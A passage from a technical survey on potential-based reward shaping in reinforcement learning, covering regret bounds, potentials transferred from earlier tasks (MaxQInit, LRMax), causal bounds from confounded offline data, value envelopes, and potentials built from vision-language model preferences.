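The limit is consistent with the savings in the corridor because UCRL2 does not use the potential as an upper bound. UCBVI-Shaped can rule out 160 of the corridor's 180 states because their caps show that a detour through them cannot be worthwhile. UCRL2 has no caps, and its bound contains the full number of states S regardless of the potential. Its optimism about an unfamiliar action depends on r_max, much as shaped R-max with W = Vmax keeps its full optimism on top of the potential.

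An upper limit on values would also help in the average-reward setting. Dai and Walter compare κ with the *optimal bias span*, the largest difference between the long-run values of two states under optimal behaviour. In the example, the span is 0.2 and κ is 2.2. Other algorithms have regret bounds that grow with the span, but they require an upper bound on it in advance.

The permitted range of rewards can also limit shaping. UCRL2 assumes that every reward lies between 0 and r_max. A move from X to Y gives a reward of 0.89 + Φ(Y), so if each reward has to stay within this range, Φ(Y) cannot exceed 0.11 and shaping cannot reduce κ below 2.09. The round trip already keeps κ from falling below 2.1, so the range adds no further restriction with these numbers.

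The potential matters more when the two directions have very different costs. If the reward in Y were 0.99 per step, the costs would be 2.2 and 0.2, and a potential of 1 in Y would reduce κ from 2.2 to 1.2. However, the reward for a successful move from X to Y would then be 1.89. Raising r_max to 1.89 to allow this would add 0.89 to the cost of every step, or 17.8 to each trip, and κ would rise to 19. Dai and Walter warn that a designer who does not know the original rewards may choose a potential that pushes the shaped rewards out of range, which makes their result hard to use as a guide to shaping.

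The theorem also limits only the change in an upper bound on regret, so the actual regret may change by more. Dai and Walter expect that shaping could have a greater effect with discounted rewards, or on model-free learners that explore by acting at random.

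## Potentials learned from earlier tasks and recorded data

A designer can work out the distance to the goal in a maze, but many tasks offer no such obvious potential. A program can often estimate V* from experience instead, using similar tasks that the learner has already solved or records of people or programs doing the same task. These estimates are usually too high in some states and too low in others, while the guarantee for R-max allows only overestimates.

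Suppose a program estimates V* in 100 states, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are admissible, meaning that none is too low, is 1 in 2^100. The program can add a margin to every estimate, but the margin has to cover the largest underestimate. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin has to be about 1.6 to make all 100 estimates admissible with probability 0.95.

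The resulting potential is admissible only with high probability. The PAC-MDP definition can still apply because it allows failure with probability at most δ. For example, if the potential is inadmissible with probability at most 0.05, and R-max fails with probability at most 0.05 when the potential is admissible, the total probability of failure is at most 0.1.

### The highest value in any earlier task

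In *lifelong reinforcement learning*, a learner faces a series of tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The tasks share states and actions but can differ in rewards and transitions. The average of the earlier optimal values is too low as an initial estimate for the next task whenever that task is better than average. *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Jinnai and colleagues, 2018) presents MaxQInit, which uses the maximum instead.

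1. The learner solves the first t tasks with the usual initial value Vmax and stores the Q-values it learns. For a pair it has not tried often enough, it stores Vmax.
2. In each later task, it starts every pair at the highest Q-value it has stored for that pair.
3. After each task, it updates these maxima.

The theorem requires

t ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min),

where p_min is the probability of the rarest task. A task with probability p is missing from t independent draws with probability (1 − p)^t, and the formula makes this at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the learner needs 62 earlier tasks if there are 21 equally likely ones, and about 3,000 if the rarest has probability 0.001.

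The learner may still not have seen every task. With 21 equally likely tasks, 62 draws include all of them only about a third of the time, so some stored maxima are probably below the true maxima over all tasks. But the potential only has to be admissible for the next task, which the learner has seen before with probability at least 1 − δ. The stored values can still be too low by the learning error ε, which adds at most ε to the permanent loss by the earlier argument about slight underestimates.

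If the next task is better than every earlier one, the method can cause lock-in. In the two-state example, suppose the reward in G varies between tasks and the learner has only seen tasks where it was 0.4 or less. Going left forever was the best policy in all of them. The stored maxima are at most 2.5 for left, 2.25 for wait and 2.385 for right. In a new task where G pays 0.95, a learner that starts from these values goes left, confirms that left is worth 2.5, and never discovers that right is worth 4.5.

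The maxima help less when the tasks differ more. If every state was close to the goal in at least one earlier task, then every state has a high maximum, and the learner explores almost as much as plain R-max.

Abel and colleagues tested the method in 11×11 grids where only the goal gives a reward and the goal's position changes between tasks. In one set of tasks the possible goals were all near one corner, and in another they were near three corners. With both R-max and Delayed Q-learning, MaxQInit always did at least as well as starting from Vmax. They also started a Q-learning learner from the values of the average task, but learners with optimistic initial values soon outperformed this learner.

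In another test, the goal was one of 21 cells near a corner, and Delayed Q-learning used the maxima from 20, 40 or 60 earlier tasks. Even 20 tasks helped, although there is then a 0.38 probability that the next goal did not appear in any of them. This is probably because neighbouring goals are nearly interchangeable. With γ = 0.95 and no slips, if the learner has seen a goal one move away from the new one, its initial values are at most 0.05 too low. A new goal in a distant corner would be a much harder test.

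### Adding the distance between tasks

MaxQInit needs a finite set of tasks and cannot use its maxima until it has encountered many of those tasks. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) derives an upper bound from a single earlier task by adding an allowance for how much the new task may differ.

For each state-action pair, let D(s,a) be the difference between the two tasks in one step:

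D(s,a) = |R(s,a) − R′(s,a)| + γ Σ V′*(s′) |T(s′|s,a) − T′(s′|s,a)|,

where R′, T′ and V′* belong to the earlier task. Differences in later steps matter too, so the full allowance d(s,a) solves an equation much like Bellman's:

d(s,a) = D(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max d(s′,a′).

The optimal values of the two tasks then differ by at most d(s,a) for every state-action pair. Swapping the two tasks in the calculation gives another valid limit, and the method uses the smaller one. The method is named after *Lipschitz continuity*, the property that a function's output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input.

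If the reward in state G of the two-state example is 0.4 in the earlier task and 0.95 in the new one, the one-step difference is 0.55 in G and zero elsewhere.

| Action | Old Q* | Allowance | Upper bound | New Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2.5 | 2.34 | 4.84 | 4.3 |
| wait | 2.25 | 2.34 | 4.59 | 4.05 |
| right | 2.39 | 2.61 | 4.99 | 4.5 |
| the action in G | 2.65 | 2.89 | 5.54 | 5 |

All four bounds are admissible, even though the new task is much better than the old one. With several earlier tasks, the learner takes the lowest of their bounds for each state-action pair, because each bound is valid on its own. MaxQInit has to take the highest stored value, because one earlier task's value does not bound another task's value.

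Computing the table requires knowledge of the new task, which the learner lacks. For each pair it has not yet explored, the learner must allow for the largest possible difference. In general this is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 19 when γ = 0.9, so the bound starts out above Vmax = 10 and is useless. Lecarpentier and colleagues therefore let the designer supply a limit D_max on the one-step difference between any two tasks. The allowance at the start of a new task is then D_max/(1 − γ) for every pair. With D_max = 0.55, the allowance is 5.5 and the bound for right is 7.89, well below 10. With D_max = 0.75, the bound for left is already 10.

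Their algorithm, LRMax, is R-max with these bounds as initial values. Each time a state-action pair becomes known, it recalculates the distances, so the bounds fall during the run. The 2009 limit on poor steps for R-max with admissible initial values applies to LRMax. No initial value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so this limit is never worse than the one for plain R-max. LRMax does need extra computation, which grows with S³A² times the number of stored tasks.

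The experiment used an 11×11 grid with three goal cells in a corner. Five versions of the task differed in the goal rewards, between 0.8 and 1, and in the chance of slipping, between 0 and 0.1. The learner faced 15 tasks from this set, for 2,000 episodes each. LRMax benefited from the second task onwards and MaxQInit from the twelfth, after which MaxQInit's values were tight enough that it needed little exploration. LRMax first collected high rewards in regions that had been good in earlier tasks, then low rewards as it explored the rest, and finally settled on the optimal policy. A learner that took the lower of the two methods' bounds for each state-action pair did best.

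If D_max is too small, the bounds can fall below Q*. In the two-state example, D_max = 0.1 gives the action right an initial value of 3.39, which is too low but harmless because it still exceeds the 2.5 from going left forever. With D_max = 0.01, the initial value is 2.49, and the learner stays on the left. The grid experiment also tried D_max = 0.1, which was probably too small for the goal cells because their rewards could differ by up to 0.2, but the learner still did well.

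The learner can also estimate D_max as the largest difference it has seen between two tasks. This is reliable only if it has probably met the two most different tasks. The theorem requires m earlier tasks with

2(1 − p_min)^m − (1 − 2p_min)^m ≤ δ.

With five equally likely tasks and δ = 0.05, that means sampling 17 tasks, compared with 14 for MaxQInit, so estimating D_max loses the advantage of starting early.

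### Records from someone who saw more than the learner

Recorded data can come from the same task the learner will face, which avoids the problem of transferring to a new task. But whoever generated the data may have reacted to something that wasn't recorded. Statisticians call this *unobserved confounding*.

Suppose a boat can cross a bay or take a detour. Crossing gives a reward of 1 on a calm day and 0 on a windy one, and the detour always gives 0.5. Six days in ten are calm. A learner that cannot sense the wind should always cross, for an average reward of 0.6. The records list the route and the reward but not the wind.

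One pilot crosses only on calm days and always earns a reward of 1, while another crosses only on windy days and never earns a reward. A program that uses the second pilot's records without accounting for this choice of days ranks the detour as best and estimates the state's value at 0.5, which is too low. More records of the same kind would not correct the error.

Mingxuan Li, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim address this problem in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. Their bound uses the recorded average only for the occasions on which the pilot took the action. For all other occasions it assumes the best possible reward, b:

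Q*(s,a) ≤ P(a|s) × (recorded average reward) + (1 − P(a|s)) × b,

where P(a|s) is the share of visits to s on which the pilot took a. With b = 1, the two sets of records give the following bounds.

| Records | Crossing | Detour | Bound for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot who crosses when calm | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Pilot who crosses when windy | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

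Both bounds for the state are at least 0.6, so the program can use the lower one, 0.7, as the potential. In longer tasks, the first part also includes the recorded average of the next state's bound, and the second part includes the highest bound of any state at the next step. The program works backwards from the end of the episode.

Li and colleagues also give the example of a robot walking down a hallway. When it is unstable, it has to match a step size it cannot observe to regain its balance. The optimal values at the start are 5 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. Estimates from the records of a demonstrator who sees the right step size are 10 for both. Estimates from the records of one who always chooses the wrong size are about −23 and −42, which would make stability look harmful. The causal bounds are 9 and 9.5 in the main text and 7.6 and 9.3 in an appendix table.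 Both pairs are above the optimal values and are higher when the robot is stable.

These bounds can be quite loose. If the records contain all four actions available in a state, the pilot took at least one of them on at most a quarter of visits to that state. If rewards are nonnegative, the bound for that action, and therefore for the state, is at least three quarters of the best conceivable value.

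The published algorithm gets somewhat tighter bounds by skipping actions that never appear in the records, but this can make the potential inadmissible. Suppose a third pilot always takes the detour. By the theorem, crossing could be worth anything up to 1, so the bound for the state is 1. The algorithm ignores crossing and returns 0.5. Because it takes the lowest bound over all sets of records, this pilot's records alone are enough to make the potential inadmissible. The proof that repeated updates converge to an upper bound assumes that every action occurs in the records. The algorithm also adds no margin for sampling error in the observed frequencies.

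### What the causal bounds do for the learner

The potential φ shapes the rewards in Q-UCB, a version of Q-learning for episodes of H steps that adds an exploration bonus. All Q-values start at zero, so an untried action in s is effectively worth φ(s), as in the W = 0 version of R-max. The analysis assumes rewards of at most 1 and requires V*(s) ≤ φ(s) ≤ H at every step. The lower bound on φ is admissibility, and the upper bound ensures that φ is at least as informative as the trivial bound H. The potential also shrinks the exploration bonus, making it proportional to the highest potential φ_max instead of H, as in the original algorithm.

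Let Δ(s,a) be the smallest amount, over the steps of the episode, by which a falls short of the best action in s. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

Σ H³φ_max²/Δ(s,a) over the pairs that the potential can rule out, plus Σ H⁴φ_max²/Δ(s,a) over the other suboptimal pairs.

Ruling out a pair therefore saves a factor of H, the number of steps in an episode. Halving φ_max saves another factor of 4 everywhere. As in UCBVI-Shaped, a pair is ruled out if the potentials of its next states imply that it is suboptimal. The printed definition requires this at only one step of the episode, and every suboptimal pair meets that requirement at the last step, where the next potential is zero. The proof uses the condition at every step, so the saving is guaranteed only for pairs that meet it at every step.

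Li and colleagues tested the method in grids where wind pushes the learner off course and only the recorded demonstrators could sense the wind. Three of the grids contain lava. In the easy and hard ones, an adventurous demonstrator took a risky route only when there was no wind. In the maze, two of the demonstrators went after coins, some of which are safe to collect only if one can sense the wind. The table gives the share of states in which the final policy was optimal. BCQ is a neural-network method that learns from the records alone.

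| Potential or method | Empty grid | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Highest recorded value | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Average recorded value | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Lowest recorded value | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| BCQ | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Q-UCB without shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The causal bound made little difference in the empty grid, where sensing the wind helps little. It was clearly better in the lava grids, where the other potentials drew the learner towards routes that are safe only for an agent that can sense the wind. The last row is a weak baseline because unshaped Q-UCB assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and these grids have negative rewards. The regret curves average only three runs.

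### Upper and lower envelopes

Reboul and Halconruy use a two-phase method that accounts for sampling error. They assume that no hidden factors influenced the recorded actions, and they calculate how large the error could be.

In the offline phase, a program has K recorded episodes of H steps. Working backwards from the last step, it computes two values for every pair:

- upper value = reward + average upper value of the next states + margin;
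- lower value = reward + average lower value of the next states − margin.

The margin depends on how many times, n, the pair occurs in the data for that step. It is

2√(variance × L/n) + (14/3) × (H − h) × L/n,

where h is the current step, L is a logarithmic factor, and the variance is that of the next states' values. For 30 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, L is about 11.9. If the variance is 1 and 9 steps remain, the margin is 5.7 after 100 samples and 0.12 after 10,000. The program splits the episodes into H groups and uses a different group for each step. This keeps the data for one step independent of the values it has already computed for later steps, which the sampling bound requires.

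With probability at least 1 − δ, Q* lies between the lower and upper values for all state-action pairs simultaneously, so the upper values are admissible. The proof relies only on the recorded data. The second phase uses the lower values for a different purpose.

In the online phase, the learner runs UCBVI and caps its estimates at the upper values, much like UCBVI-Shaped. It also uses both envelopes to set the exploration bonus. If every state is worth between 9 and 10, an upper bound alone allows next-state values to vary by up to 10. Adding the lower bound reduces that range to at most 1, so the learner can use a much smaller bonus. The β framework also has a lower estimate, but it ties the two bounds together by a single factor.

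Let R be the largest difference between the highest upper value and the lowest lower value at any step, let D be the largest gap between the envelopes at any one state, and let P be the number of pairs whose upper value is at least V*(s). With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the regret after T episodes is at most of order

R × (√(THP) + P + √T) + D × (√(THP) + SHP + SH√T),

without logarithmic factors. More recorded data shrinks D towards zero, but R cannot fall below the true spread of optimal values. A second theorem replaces D with

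√(H⁵/(K × d_min)) + H³/(K × d_min),

where d_min is the smallest probability with which the recorded policy reaches any state at its step. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

In one set of experiments, the task had 10 steps with 20 states each, and the program used 6,000 recorded episodes. Even if the recorded policy reached all 20 states equally often, the first term would be √(100,000 × 20/6,000), or about 18. No gap can exceed 10 in this task, so the second theorem gives no useful bound at this size. The method still had lower regret than UCBVI without recorded data. It also beat a version that used only the upper envelope, especially when all optimal values were high and close together. In another experiment, regret fell as the number of recorded episodes rose.

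Reboul and Halconruy also tried adding the recorded transitions to the online learner's own counts. For the same amount of data, this worked better than the envelopes, so the envelopes are mainly useful when the online learner is not allowed access to the records, for example because they contain confidential data.

The second theorem assumes that the recorded policy reaches every state. If the policy never tries an action in some state, the margin for that pair equals the full number of remaining steps, so its upper value stays at or above anything achievable. Poor coverage therefore leads to more exploration but keeps the upper values valid, which the causal algorithm does not ensure because it skips missing actions. Hidden influences on the recorded actions are more serious. The records of the pilot who crosses only in wind would produce a narrow envelope around zero for crossing, and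 more data would make it narrower. The envelopes can also be wrong if the task has changed since the recording. Reboul and Halconruy suggest that a version for related tasks would need an additional term for the distance between them, as in LRMax.

### Preferences from vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use such a model to build a potential from a short description of the goal. The model receives two images of a robot at work and answers which one is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score for each image, such that a larger difference in score means a higher probability of being preferred. The potential is

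Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(score of s),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Terminal states have potential zero. The program keeps collecting answers and updating the potential while the robot learns.

The method does not guarantee admissibility, and Müller and Kudenko do not claim that it does; they rely on policy invariance. Their potential is far too low to be admissible. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step after it completes the task, and episodes in one of the two test environments last 500 steps. If γ is 0.99 and the robot can finish the task in 50 steps, its starting state is worth about 60, but the potential never exceeds 0.9. R-max with this potential and W = 0 would stop exploring as soon as it found any route worth more than 0.9, however slow.

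Multiplying the potential by 100 would not solve the problem, because preferences only rank the states. A state near the bottom of the ranking would still have a potential close to zero, even if the robot could finish quickly from there. An admissible potential would need a separate upper bound on V*.

The experiments used SAC, a learner that keeps its actions random by design and so does not depend on optimistic values. Müller and Kudenko first tested two fairly small models on 10,000 image pairs per task. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

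| Task | Correct answers | Effect on learning, compared with the goal reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | faster |
| Top burner | 70.2% | faster |
| Light switch | 60.4% | faster |
| Button press | 59.4% | faster, and better than a hand-designed reward |
| Window open | 54.7% | faster |
| Door open | 48.5% | slightly faster |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | slightly faster |

At least 80% of the time, the model for the last four tasks chose whichever image came second. Each learning curve averages five runs, so the small gains in the last two rows may be chance. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks.

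They also replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate, and ran the door task 20 times at each rate. Learning was clearly faster at accuracies of 60% and above. When every answer was wrong, the potential rewarded the robot for moving away from the goal, and early learning tended to be slower than with no potential. The robot still learned to open the door eventually, because SAC's random actions kept producing data that the potential discouraged it from collecting.
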